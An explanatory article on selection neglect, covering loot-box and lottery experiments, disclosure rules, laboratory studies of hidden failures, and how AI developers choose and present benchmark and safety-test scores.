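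The sellers understood roughly what the features would do. Those with no choice of presentation guessed that buyers would expect 6.6 top prizes in 100 draws, while those with a choice guessed between 15 and 18. Sellers also asked for higher prices when they could add a highlighted sample. The average price was 24 coins for sellers with no choice, 34 for those who could add only a sample, and 38 for those who could use both features. The option to censor the odds did not significantly raise average prices, even though censoring had the larger effect on buyers. In short written explanations, sellers who had used either feature mostly mentioned making the lottery seem more valuable, while those who had shown the plain odds mostly mentioned simplicity and clarity.

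All these participants came from the same pool. The buyers knew that a seller had chosen what they saw, but still gave much higher estimates when the odds were censored. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments in which buyers were too trusting of sellers who didn't disclose quality. People may find it easier to think of a persuasive presentation than to see through one.

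Buyers who saw the full odds estimated the chance of winning at 4.9% on average, even though the screen stated it as 1%. That average may not reflect a typical buyer's estimate. If 85% of these buyers answered correctly, as in the 2024 control group, the others' estimates would have to average about 27% to produce it. Buyers who saw the full odds also bid about three times the lottery's average payout, so deceptive presentation did not cause all of the overpayment. Bids rose to more than five times the average payout when the lottery had both deceptive features.

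The evidence that the highlighted sample raises beliefs and prices is again weaker than the evidence that censored odds do. The sample raised the average belief by a statistically significant 4.5 points, but the 3.7-coin rise in price was only marginally significant. Adding a sample to a lottery that already had censored odds did not significantly change beliefs or prices, whereas in 2024 it had raised both.

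In these comparisons, sellers decided which presentation a buyer saw, a weakness that the 2024 experiment avoided. The computer had drawn the 400 outcomes beforehand, so a seller who looked at the list could have shown it when it contained five top prizes and left it out when it contained one. Buyers also learned the seller's price after each round. Sellers who showed a highlighted sample tended to charge more than those who could have shown one and didn't, and seeing these higher prices may have encouraged buyers to bid more in later rounds. Chance decided which options each seller had, so comparing buyers across those groups would have been safer than comparing them by the presentation they saw, as the main results do.

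Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues calculated what each lottery would be worth if the buyer's belief were correct. Averaged over all presentations, this was 17.6 coins, close to the average bid of 16.6, and they infer that people overspent because of inflated beliefs and not simply because they enjoy gambling. But buyers with full odds bid more than their beliefs implied, offering 12.7 coins for lotteries worth 9.1 by their own beliefs, while buyers with censored odds bid less, offering 20.0 coins for lotteries worth 27.5. Beliefs clearly matter, but they don't fully explain the bids.

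In both experiments, participants who said they had ever spent more than they planned on real loot boxes tended to bid higher. The relationship was weak, and in the 2025 data it was no longer significant after controlling for problem gambling. Stated beliefs did not predict overspending in either experiment. Bids may therefore be some guide to spending outside the laboratory, but there is less reason to think that stated beliefs are.

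### What happens after a shop sells a winning ticket

State lotteries offer a test with real customers. When a shop sells a jackpot ticket, local people hear about a rare win that gives them no information about the shop's next ticket. Guryan and Kearney (2005), in *Lucky Stores, Gambling, and Addiction*, studied weekly sales at all of the roughly 24,400 lottery retailers in Texas between January 2000 and June 2002. A busy shop is more likely to sell a winner because it sells more tickets, so they compared shops with the same sales in the week of the draw, where only luck determined which shop sold the winning ticket.

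In the following week, the winning shop's sales of that game rose relative to sales at other shops. The rise was 12% for the game with the smallest jackpots, 22% for the middle one and 38% for Lotto Texas, whose jackpots ran into the millions. Sales stayed higher for up to 40 weeks. They showed no such difference in the weeks before the win, which supports the view that the win caused the increase. The effect was larger in neighbourhoods with more high school dropouts, elderly people and households on public assistance.

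In the published version of their study, *Gambling at Lucky Stores*, Guryan and Kearney (2008) favour the explanation that customers believed a shop that had sold a winning ticket was lucky. An innocent alternative is that a win reminds people that the lottery exists or makes playing more fun. Shops that had sold a winner often advertised the fact, although a telephone survey found that their advertising was otherwise the same as other shops'. Guryan and Kearney report that the pattern of sales across games and shops does not fit most explanations based on advertising.

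The study did not measure customers' beliefs, and even a weak belief in lucky shops could change sales a lot. Every shop sells tickets with the same odds at the same price, so someone who thinks a shop might be lucky loses almost nothing by going there. Total sales in the area rose at first, so some people spent more than they would have otherwise. There was no clear evidence that this increase lasted, and the winning shop's later gains may have come entirely from its competitors.

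Customers behave similarly online. *Selling to Biased Believers* (Lien and Yuan, 2015) found that buyers preferred online lottery vendors who had sold winning tickets before, and that the vendors adapted their sales strategies to this preference. The vendors thus did in a real market what the sellers did in the 2025 experiment. *Representativeness Biases and Lucky Store Effects* reports the same preference in a large online marketplace for the Chinese national lottery. In its model, a single win can make a buyer think that a shop is more likely to sell another winning ticket.

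### News about winners

Cordes and colleagues suggest that news about lottery winners could act like their highlighted sample and lead people to overspend, but they did not test this. Coverage seems to favour winners. *Why do gamblers over-report wins?* (Jamieson, Mushquash and Mazmanian, 2003) cites two earlier studies in which most media stories about gambling were about wins.

A survey of 115 gamblers found little sign that stories of big lottery wins affect ticket buying. 67% said that reading about a huge win gave them no urge to buy tickets, and another 20% reported only a slight urge. About 81% said they had never bought extra tickets because of such a story. But people may not notice what influences them, or may not want to admit it. The same gamblers were much more willing to believe that their own stories of winning had led others to gamble more.

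Almost all of the gamblers (98%) said that most or all gamblers lose more than they win, but only 47% said this of themselves. The researchers recruited volunteers online, partly through gambling forums, and some may really have won more than they lost. But the gap is large enough to suggest that people can know the general odds and still believe they are an exception. This could also explain why some buyers in the loot-box experiments gave answers above 1 in 100 even though they could see the true odds.

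### Rules on disclosing loot-box odds

If censored odds cause most of the harm, an obvious remedy is to make companies publish the odds in full. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) describes how several countries have tried this. China has legally required companies to publish loot-box odds since 2017, Taiwan since 2023 and South Korea since March 2024. The South Korean rules require the probability of each outcome, which would prevent a company from hiding the chance of the best item inside a broad tier.

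Xiao and Park checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in South Korea soon after the law took effect. Ninety sold loot boxes, and 84.4% of these games published the odds, although many could have made them more prominent and easier to reach. Earlier studies in China had found that compliance seemed almost complete, but the odds were often hard to find, and companies often omitted them for less important loot boxes.

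Compliance has been worse where the industry regulates itself. The British trade body Ukie published principles in 2023 and gave companies a year to follow them. Xiao and Lund, in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in the UK before and after the deadline. Only 8.6% of the games with loot boxes gave the odds for every loot box the researchers found. Games that had broken the rules before the deadline were still breaking them months later, even after the researchers sent the evidence to Ukie and Apple. Ukie rejected the study and raised its concerns with the government (Figueiredo, 2025, *UK gaming sector pushes back against study criticizing loot box use*).

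The British figure of 8.6% depends on a strict standard and is not directly comparable with the South Korean one. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) used a looser standard with data from 2021, when about a third of the British games with loot boxes published no odds at all. The difference between the two British results means that many games publish odds for only some of their loot boxes, not that disclosure collapsed in between.

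Published odds can also be false. In January 2024, South Korea's Fair Trade Commission fined the games company Nexon 11.6 billion won (about $8.9 million at the time) for deliberately giving players incorrect odds in Maple Story. Players could not have discovered this from the published odds, and the investigation relied on internal company documents.

It is much less clear whether accurate odds change what players spend. Xiao and Park point out that no government tested the measure before adopting it, and they found no published research on whether players understand the percentages. In a survey of Chinese players who had seen published odds, about 20% said they spent less as a result, about 10% said they spent more, and most said the odds had made no difference.

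## Experiments on whether people allow for failures they are not shown

People who see mostly successes have to allow for the missing failures themselves, unless they are given accurate odds. In economists' experiments, many participants don't allow for them enough, an error called selection neglect. The size of this error varies a great deal between experiments, and in one it almost disappeared.

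### Why silence should count as bad news

In theory, a seller gains nothing by hiding bad news from a careful buyer. Suppose a seller knows that a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers consider each equally likely. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent, but can't lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect an average quality of 3, so a seller with a 4 or a 5 does better by proving it. Silence then implies a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a seller with a 3 also speaks up. The same reasoning applies to a seller with a 2, and only a seller with a 1 has no reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling. A buyer who follows the argument treats silence as a sign of the worst quality.

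The argument assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, because a seller who never measured the quality has an innocent reason for saying nothing. It also assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from silence. If they keep believing that a silent seller offers a quality of 3, sellers with a 1 or a 2 profit from saying nothing.

Jin, Luca and Martin tested a disclosure game of this kind in a 2021 study. According to the summary in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022), the people who held the information disclosed it at a high rate, as the theory predicts. When they disclosed nothing, the recipients were not sceptical enough and thought the hidden values were better than they were.

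### Averaging only the numbers on the screen

One reason for such mistakes may be that people don't think about what is missing. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, tested this at the University of Bonn. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimate was to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and said whether the average would be above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as that answer, and added others only if there were fewer than three of these. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

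In one task, participants who had guessed "above" saw 150, 130, 110 and 70. The two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 130 + 110 + 70 + 2 × 70) / 6 = 100

Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 115. The 74 participants with hidden numbers answered 107.8 on average. A control group of 38, who had the same information but saw a 70 on the screen in place of each hidden number, answered 98.8 on average.

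Enke placed every answer on a scale where 0 is the best estimate and 1 is the average of the visible numbers. An answer of 107.8 in this task scores about 0.5, and the mean score over all eight tasks was 0.49.

That mean combines people who behaved very differently. Enke looked for the rule that best fitted each person's answers, using 224 participants from three versions of the experiment, and classified about 74 as roughly correct and 51 as ignoring the hidden numbers completely. The classification is loose, because a typical participant's rule fitted only three of their eight answers. But among the more consistent half of participants, 87% either corrected fully or did not correct at all. The less consistent half also erred towards the visible average.

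Most participants could have done the necessary calculation. When Enke asked them directly for the average of numbers known to lie above or below 100, almost 80% answered correctly. In another version, without selection, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four at random, so the sensible guess for each hidden number was 100. Many of the 75 participants still averaged only the numbers they saw, which suggests that they did not think about the hidden ones at all.

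### Learning from projects that other people chose

People also see a selected record when they learn from others who decided to do something. Those who decided against it have no result to report. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023), in *Everyday econometricians*, studied this with 192 participants in Berlin. In the later rounds, investing in a project cost €1 and paid €3.40 if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Participants knew this rule, but saw only one of the dice before deciding. If that die shows s, the project succeeds with probability

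(s² − s) / 200

which is 15% for a 6, 28% for an 8 and 36% for a 9. Investing pays on average only if the chance of success is above 1/3.4, or about 29%. A careful participant who cares only about average earnings therefore invests on a 9 or a 10, which means in a fifth of all projects.

Participants also saw how earlier projects had turned out for each value of their own die. The record included only projects that two other group members had invested in, and those members had seen different dice. If the other members invest whenever their own die shows at least 6, the projects in the record tend to have a high number on a die the participant can't see. A project with a 6 on the participant's die then succeeds 30% of the time in the record, twice the true rate and just enough to make investing look worthwhile. Someone who assumed the record was representative of all projects would invest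 in half of them.

In the last five of 20 rounds, participants shown the selected record invested about 36% of the time. A control group whose record also included the rejected projects invested 28% of the time. The selected record raised investment by 8 percentage points, far less than the 30 points that completely ignoring the selection would have produced. The control group also invested more than the 20% expected of a careful participant, so selection can't explain all of the investment above that level.

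The human participants' error grew when Barron and colleagues replaced one group member with a computer that knew all three dice and invested only in winners. The participants' investment rate rose to about 42%, because the record now contained even fewer failures. In another version, all three group members saw the same die, and the participants' rate fell back to about the level of the control group. Because everyone based their decision on the same number, the record for projects with a 9 no longer over-represented those with high numbers on the other dice.

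The Berlin experiment could not show how many individuals made the error, because a person who invests often may enjoy the risk. Barron and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with about 1,000 people, who made the dice decision once for each possible number. They also chose whether to enter two sets of lotteries with stated odds. One set used the true chances of success from the dice game, and the other used the inflated chances that the selected record suggested.

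Of the 202 people in the main version, 47% invested exactly as often in the dice game as in the lotteries with inflated odds, and another 25% invested even more often. Only 3% behaved as if they knew the true odds and not the inflated ones. However, people who saw no record also invested too often, perhaps because they were unsure of the odds and chose something near the middle. Some of the 47% may therefore have matched the inflated odds by coincidence.

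Barron and colleagues checked this by lowering the winning total from 22 to 17, so that a careful person would invest more than half the time. People without a record then came closer to the correct choices, but 48% of those with a selected record still matched the inflated odds, and 6% matched the true ones.

### Following examples known to be one-sided

The Bonn and Berlin experiments required some arithmetic, but people can also misjudge a simple list of successes. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) asked people to bet on one of two unnamed company founders, a college graduate or a dropout. Participants won $1 if their founder's company became worth over $1 billion. Before betting, some saw five graduates who had founded such companies, others saw five dropouts, and the rest saw no examples. Both lists used the same companies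 (Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp), which each had graduate and dropout founders.

The analysis covered the 1,317 of 1,650 recruits who passed every comprehension check. Those who saw examples had to confirm that the researchers had picked these founders for having graduated or dropped out, and that the bet concerned founders from a representative database. Even so, 87% of those who saw graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 47% of those who saw no examples and 32% of those who saw dropouts.

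The 55-point gap between the two lists probably exaggerates the change in people's beliefs. A very slight preference can decide a choice between two options, and a person with no opinion loses nothing by following the examples. The stakes were also tiny, because Lifchits and colleagues gave each founder a 1 in 500 chance of success, which made a bet worth a fifth of a cent on average. The examples also came with a sentence reporting that some people believe graduates (or dropouts) are more likely to succeed. This may have influenced bets, although the next sentence mentioned that there were plenty of counterexamples.

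Lifchits and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in their bets, to see how far beliefs had moved. On a scale from −100 (certain of the dropout) to 100 (certain of the graduate), the average was 45 among those who had seen graduates and −21 among those who had seen dropouts. But even among people who had seen no examples, 74% described themselves as at least "fairly confident".

Many participants also made up reasons that fitted their examples, although the researchers had offered none. Some wrote that graduates are persistent, and others that dropouts are creative. Among people who gave a causal explanation, 85% of those who had seen graduates argued for the graduate, compared with 38% of those who had seen dropouts.

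### When students knew exactly what was hidden

López-Pérez and colleagues found a case where people corrected well for results they were not shown. They gave each of 186 students at the University of Valencia a virtual urn of 100 balls. The urn was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red balls, and the rest were blue. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, returning each one to the urn before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball but showed each blue ball with a probability of 10%. The students then guessed the number of red balls in the urn and could win €10 for a correct answer.

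The display greatly exaggerated the share of red balls. With 40 red balls in the urn, five draws produce an average of two red and three blue balls. The student sees every red ball but an average of only 0.3 blue balls, so about 87% of the visible balls are red. No urn in the experiment had more than 60% red balls, so a display like this should have made students suspicious.

The experiment had three groups of 62 students. Students who knew the exact rule for hiding balls guessed "60" in 31% of cases, close to the one-third of cases in which that guess should be correct. Those who knew only that some draws were hidden guessed it in 53% of cases, and those who did not know that any were hidden guessed it in 57%. The difference between these last two groups is small enough to be due to chance. A vague warning therefore had little or no effect, while the exact rule removed the error on average.

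The students with the vague warning knew the total number of draws, since the instructions told them that the computer drew five balls per round. But they didn't know whether any of the hidden balls were red, so they couldn't calculate the share of red balls. Students who knew the rule could divide the number of red balls they had seen by the total number of draws. In the same way, five reported successes in a hundred attempts give a success rate of 5% only if the report includes every success.

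The students in the other two groups may not have reasoned badly. López-Pérez and colleagues point out that even a statistically sophisticated person who didn't know the rule could conclude from a few visible balls that nothing was hidden. But their guesses were less accurate. The prize was won by 55% of the students who knew the rule, 47% of those with a vague warning and 39% of those with none. All three groups were about equally confident, and their confidence tended to rise over the ten rounds. Each group took part in a single session, so something unusual about one session could have affected the comparison.

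### Which corrections worked

Most of these experiments included an attempt to reduce the error. Enke's results in the table use the scale from 0 (correct) to 1 (ignoring the hidden numbers).

| Correction | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hint to consider the numbers not shown | Enke | Average error fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and the median from 0.50 to 0.10 |
| Feedback on six earlier tasks | Enke | No improvement |
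| Seeing two other people's answers | Enke | Most people kept their own answer |
| Simpler or fewer numbers | Enke | Error fell by 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Explaining how the dice decide success | Barron and colleagues | Less overinvestment, but the error remained |
| Two dice instead of three | Barron and colleagues | Choices moved about a third of the way from the inflated odds to the true ones |
| Leading questions about the problem | Barron and colleagues | No improvement |
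| Showing how many earlier projects others had chosen | Barron and colleagues | No improvement |
| Confirming that the examples are selected | Lifchits and colleagues | Large effect of examples remained, but everyone who saw examples took this step, so its own effect is unknown |
| Vague warning about hidden draws | López-Pérez and colleagues | No significant improvement |
| Exact rule for hiding draws | López-Pérez and colleagues | No error on average |

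The results for prompts seem to conflict. Enke's one-line hint on the screen worked quite well. Lifchits and colleagues note that Koehler and Mercer also found prompts useful in a 2009 study of mutual fund advertisements. Fund companies tend to advertise their best performers, and investors respond as if nobody had selected them. López-Pérez and colleagues give the example of a reader who sees an advertisement for two successful funds and then learns that the company runs 28 others. The reader will probably suspect that the company picked its best two. In the dice experiment, however, even a series of leading questions made no difference.

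A likely explanation is that a prompt helps only people who can work out the answer once they remember the hidden cases. In Enke's experiment, participants only had to fill in a 70 or a 130 for each missing number. In the dice experiment, they had to calculate probabilities for three dice, which many people would struggle to do even if they knew exactly what was wrong with the record. The students given a vague warning about the urn couldn't make an exact correction because they didn't know the rule.

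The experiments also had different results on whether people allow for what they are not shown once they know the rule for leaving things out. The students in the urn experiment did, but participants in Bonn and Berlin knew the rule and still made large errors. López-Pérez and colleagues suggest that their urn task was easier because it involved only two colours and one division.

Enke's tests with simpler numbers support this explanation. Enke analyzed tasks where every hidden number had to be a 70, so the correction was equally easy for everyone. Some participants saw awkward numbers such as 104, 114, 148 and 150, while others saw only 130s. Those with the awkward numbers ignored the hidden ones more often, apparently because the extra arithmetic left them with less attention for what was missing.

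### Experience, expertise and the presenter's motives

Enke's participants learned the true average and how much their guess would have earned after each practice task, but did no better afterwards. More practice may not be enough either. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté* (Esponda and Vespa, 2015), participants voted 100 times between a risky project and a safe one. Two computers also voted, and the majority decided. The computers were better than chance at recognising good risky projects, so the group chose the risky project more often when it was good. Participants saw how the risky project turned out only when the group chose it, so the outcomes they saw made it look better than it was.

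Correcting for the selection took only simple counting. A participant's vote mattered only when the two computers disagreed, so the participant could just count how often the risky project succeeded in rounds where they had cast the deciding vote for it. After 100 rounds, essentially nobody had fully corrected for the selection. The typical participant gave rounds where they had the deciding vote about three times as much weight as the others, but this reduced the error only slightly because such rounds made up just a third of the total.

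Expertise does little to prevent this error. In the urn experiment, students who had taken more statistics courses and students of science or engineering were no less likely to overestimate the number of red balls. López-Pérez and colleagues report that Koehler and Mercer found expert investors responded to the selected funds much as novices did. Enke, however, found smaller errors among people with better school grades. People who took longer also did slightly better, but the relationship was so weak that moving from full neglect to a correct answer would have taken about four extra minutes per task, compared with an average time of 48 seconds.

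It is less clear whether people are more careful when they know the presenter gains from a good impression. The experiments with numbers, dice and urns can't answer this, because nobody stood to gain from misleading the participants. When presenters did stand to gain, people were still too trusting, as with the receivers in the disclosure game, the investors who saw fund advertisements, and the loot-box buyers who knew that a seller had chosen what they saw. Lifchits and colleagues also cite a 1996 mock-trial study by Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, in which one-sided arguments swayed participants who knew they had heard only one side.

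### How many people make no error

The share of people who correct fully depends on the task and on how strictly the researchers define a correct answer. It was about a third in Enke's main experiments, 3% to 6% in the online dice experiment, and close to zero in the experiment with 100 votes. The dice figure is probably too low. It counts only people who invested exactly as often as they did with the true odds, and it leaves out the 4% to 6% who invested equally often in all three situations, some of whom may have known the true odds.

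In the urn experiment, students who knew the rule were right on average, but only 57% of their individual guesses matched the best answer. About 16% fitted the visible share of red balls better than the true share in the draws. Some of these students may have neglected the hidden balls too, while others may have made arithmetic mistakes.

Esponda and Vespa mention earlier experiments in which participants knew the underlying odds from the start. Under some conditions, nearly half of them learned to correct for selection. In the versions of Enke's experiment that used simpler or fewer numbers, the median error was zero.

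## How AI developers report benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. To interpret a score, readers need to know how many attempts the system made at each task and how the developer turned those attempts into one number. Similarly, students in the urn experiment allowed for hidden results when they knew the exact rule for hiding them, but a vague warning made little or no difference.

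A developer can report a single attempt per task, an average of several complete runs, a best-of-n result, or a majority vote, in which the system answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on the score, while voting and best-of-n usually raise the score.

### A sample of recent scores

The table is a small sample of scores from two documents. One is *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026. The other is Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, published in June 2026. A system card is a developer's report on its own tests of a new model. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, describes how Anthropic calculated the scores in its card. The sample includes nothing from Google or Meta, so it can't show how common each practice is. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before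 it answers.

| Score | How the developer calculated it | Number of attempts | Where it is explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Tier 4: 97.6% | Highest score at any effort | Not stated | Note below the tables |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3: 99.9% | Highest score at any effort | Not stated | Note below the tables, plus a footnote on the set-up |
| GPT-6 Astra, ExploitBench: 100% | Highest score at any effort | Not stated | Note below the tables |
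| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench: 88.0% | Single attempt | One | Main text |
| GPT-6 Astra, SRE-Bench: 99.2% | At least one success (pass@4) | Four | Main text |
| Claude Fable 5, coding benchmarks | Average at maximum effort, unless noted | Five | Page 253 of the system card |

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, and OpenAI used the lower figure in its score table. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in a single attempt and 68.7% within four. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so it evidently had little chance on many of them, which neither figure alone would have shown.

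For most other scores, OpenAI gives a single sentence below the tables: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." Readers learn that OpenAI chose the best of several effort settings, but not how many runs it made at each. Choosing the best setting is reasonable when users can choose it too, and the setting can greatly affect the score. According to Digital Applied, Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode Diamond at low effort and 30.9% at maximum effort.

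Maximum effort doesn't always give the best score, however. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 to state that the model did best on one benchmark, Vending-Bench, at "high" effort, not "max" as first reported. When several settings are about equally good, the highest score also partly reflects luck, because scores are noisy.

Readers can sometimes infer from the scores how many times a model was tested. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, matches 40 correct answers out of 41. The three Claude models in the same comparison scored 87.8%, 87.8% and 73.2%, which match 36, 36 and 30 out of 41. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% is very close to 34 out of 41. Averages over several runs would rarely all fall so close to whole numbers of correct answers, so each score probably comes from one run. If so, one more or one fewer correct answer would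 change a score by 2.4 percentage points.

OpenAI built a newer version of ExploitBench from 20 recent security flaws in the Chrome browser, and GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on it. A single pass-or-fail attempt at each flaw would give a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have either combined several attempts or given partial credit. The announcement doesn't explain which.

The number of runs matters most when scores are close. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 73.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73.7%. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of at least 2.2 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs on a similar benchmark, so these three scores don't establish a ranking. Averaging five runs, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, reduces chance variation by more than half. Anthropic has sometimes averaged many more runs. *Frontier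 Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a single-attempt success rate of 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, averaged over 25 trials.

OpenAI's tables are less one-sided than a list of lottery wins. Of their 40 rows of results, 27 include at least one model from another company, and GPT-6 Astra scored lower than a competitor in five of those. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, it scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. OpenAI still chose which benchmarks to include, but failed tasks lower the score on each one.

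A list of achievements can leave out failed attempts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) begins with several successes from testing before release, including three working electronic devices that the models designed from scratch. The opening does not give the number of attempts for any of these successes. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) describes a table of fourteen benchmarks that Anthropic posted the same evening. Readers can learn more from this table than from the list about how often the model fails.

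### Scores from different set-ups

Two scores on the same benchmark may also come from different set-ups. OpenAI's table for ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar environments, shows 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, the software that connects a model to its task. This harness changes two settings, and OpenAI says the changes better match real-world performance.

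A commenter under kibae's forum post *GPT-6 Astra* called the comparison misleading, because the benchmark's scorecard has an estimate of about 30% for Sol with the same harness. If so, Astra's score is about three times Sol's, not thirteen times as in the table. The blog article *GPT-6 Astra* by noze contrasts the 99.9% with a figure of 63% "from those who measure it". Both disputes concern details that a reader of the headline score would miss, though neither is about the number of attempts.

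Another OpenAI footnote similarly changes a comparison. On the new version of ExploitBench, the table shows 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. In the footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to a limit of 300 turns, which customers using the model at its highest setting would not face. Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

Safeguards complicate comparisons with Anthropic's models. When Claude Fable's safeguards block a request, a less capable fallback model may answer it. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, partly because testers could not easily tell which model had answered.

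In November 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI noted that Fable's result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model, so the two scores may cover different numbers of tasks. The exclusion could have raised or lowered Fable's score, depending on how well it would have done on those nine tasks.

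Developers often copy competitors' scores instead of running the tests themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 states that figures for other companies' models generally come from those companies or from public leaderboards. If Anthropic averages its own runs and copies a competitor's highest score across effort levels, the comparison slightly favours the competitor.

### xAI's chart for Grok 3

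In February 2025, xAI published a chart that started a public argument about this kind of mismatch. The chart compared its new model, Grok 3, with competitors on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition math problems with whole-number answers. For two versions of Grok 3, xAI showed the single-attempt score and then extended the bar to the score from a majority vote over 64 attempts, written cons@64 (for "consensus"). With voting, Grok 3 reached 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. The bar for OpenAI's o3-mini-high showed only a single-attempt score, so Grok 3 appeared to be ahead.

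Kyle Wiggers described a dispute over how xAI reported Grok 3's scores in TechCrunch's *Did xAI lie about Grok 3's benchmarks?* (2025). OpenAI employees objected that xAI had left out the score o3-mini-high got when it answered each question 64 times and its most common answer counted. On single attempts, o3-mini-high had beaten both versions of Grok 3, which xAI was advertising as the world's smartest AI. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although Wiggers noted that those compared OpenAI's models only with each other. Someone else then made a chart with majority-vote scores for almost every model. AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that it still didn't show the cost of reaching each model's best score.

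xAI had disclosed the voting on the chart, and nobody needed to dispute any individual number to show that the comparison was unfair. A reader could have compared the single-attempt parts of the bars. But that required knowing what cons@64 meant and noticing that one company's bar had no such extension.

Majority voting is a legitimate way to use a model. Unlike pass@64, it doesn't require the answer key, so a customer who pays for 64 answers can get the same benefit. Voting works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered among many numbers, a vote over 64 attempts will almost always be right. But if it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will be right only about 3% of the time.

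Voting also requires answers that are easy to compare. It works for AIME, where every answer is a whole number, but it can't be applied directly to essays or large computer programs. The single-attempt score is more relevant to a customer who asks a question once or needs a long piece of writing.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers could make many attempts at a high ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. Visitors to the site see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine the rankings. Developers can also enter unreleased models privately.

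*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 study by Singh and colleagues that included the experiment with two identical models, examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The study found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many scores is prone to the winner's curse, and in the study's simulations the highest score rose with the number of variants.

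The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI received about 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Developers can use this data to train models for the kinds of questions that visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues added Arena data to a small model's training, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This gain shows that the data can be valuable, but it doesn't measure how much any company raised its position on the actual leaderboard.

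The leaderboard's operators replied that the study contained factual errors, including wrong counts of the models each company tested. They also called the simulation flawed, since a variant may score higher because it really is better, and compared it to complaining that the best three-point shooter in basketball has an above-average record. They said developers can't simply report their highest score from private testing, because the leaderboard's policy is to publish scores only for released models. They did agree with a suggestion to change how the site chooses which models to compare.

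The basketball comparison is partly fair, because a company that tests 27 variants and releases the best one may well give its customers a better model. But part of the winning score comes from luck. New votes after release would gradually remove that part, especially if the site's operators discarded the votes from private testing. New votes would not remove an advantage gained by training on the site's data, which could raise a model's ranking without improving its other work as much.

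The rule about released models had also proved hard to enforce. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena score for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and differed from the version it released to the public.

### When the maximum is the right figure

For some safety questions, the highest result is the one that matters, because an attacker who can make many attempts may need only one to work. If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing a working attack on each attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one. This assumes that each attempt takes little time or money and that the attacker can recognise a success. If a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the attacker may not get another, and the success rate of a single attempt matters again.

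*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Under this standard, developers would report representative statistics, such as the mean or maximum, along with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.

In safety testing, developers can have an incentive to report low scores. High coding scores help sell a model, but high scores on a test of weapons knowledge may delay its release or lead to a requirement for stronger safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues warn that developers sometimes report results only for models with safeguards already applied. Those models may seem less dangerous than they would be if users bypassed the safeguards. Leaving out a model's highest score could also make it seem less dangerous.

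Anthropic reported a maximum score when it tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of its model with looser safeguards, could help people with difficult biological tasks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that a team of experts on phages, viruses that infect bacteria, submitted the highest-rated report. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This low maximum is more reassuring than a low average, which could have hidden one excellent plan among many poor ones.

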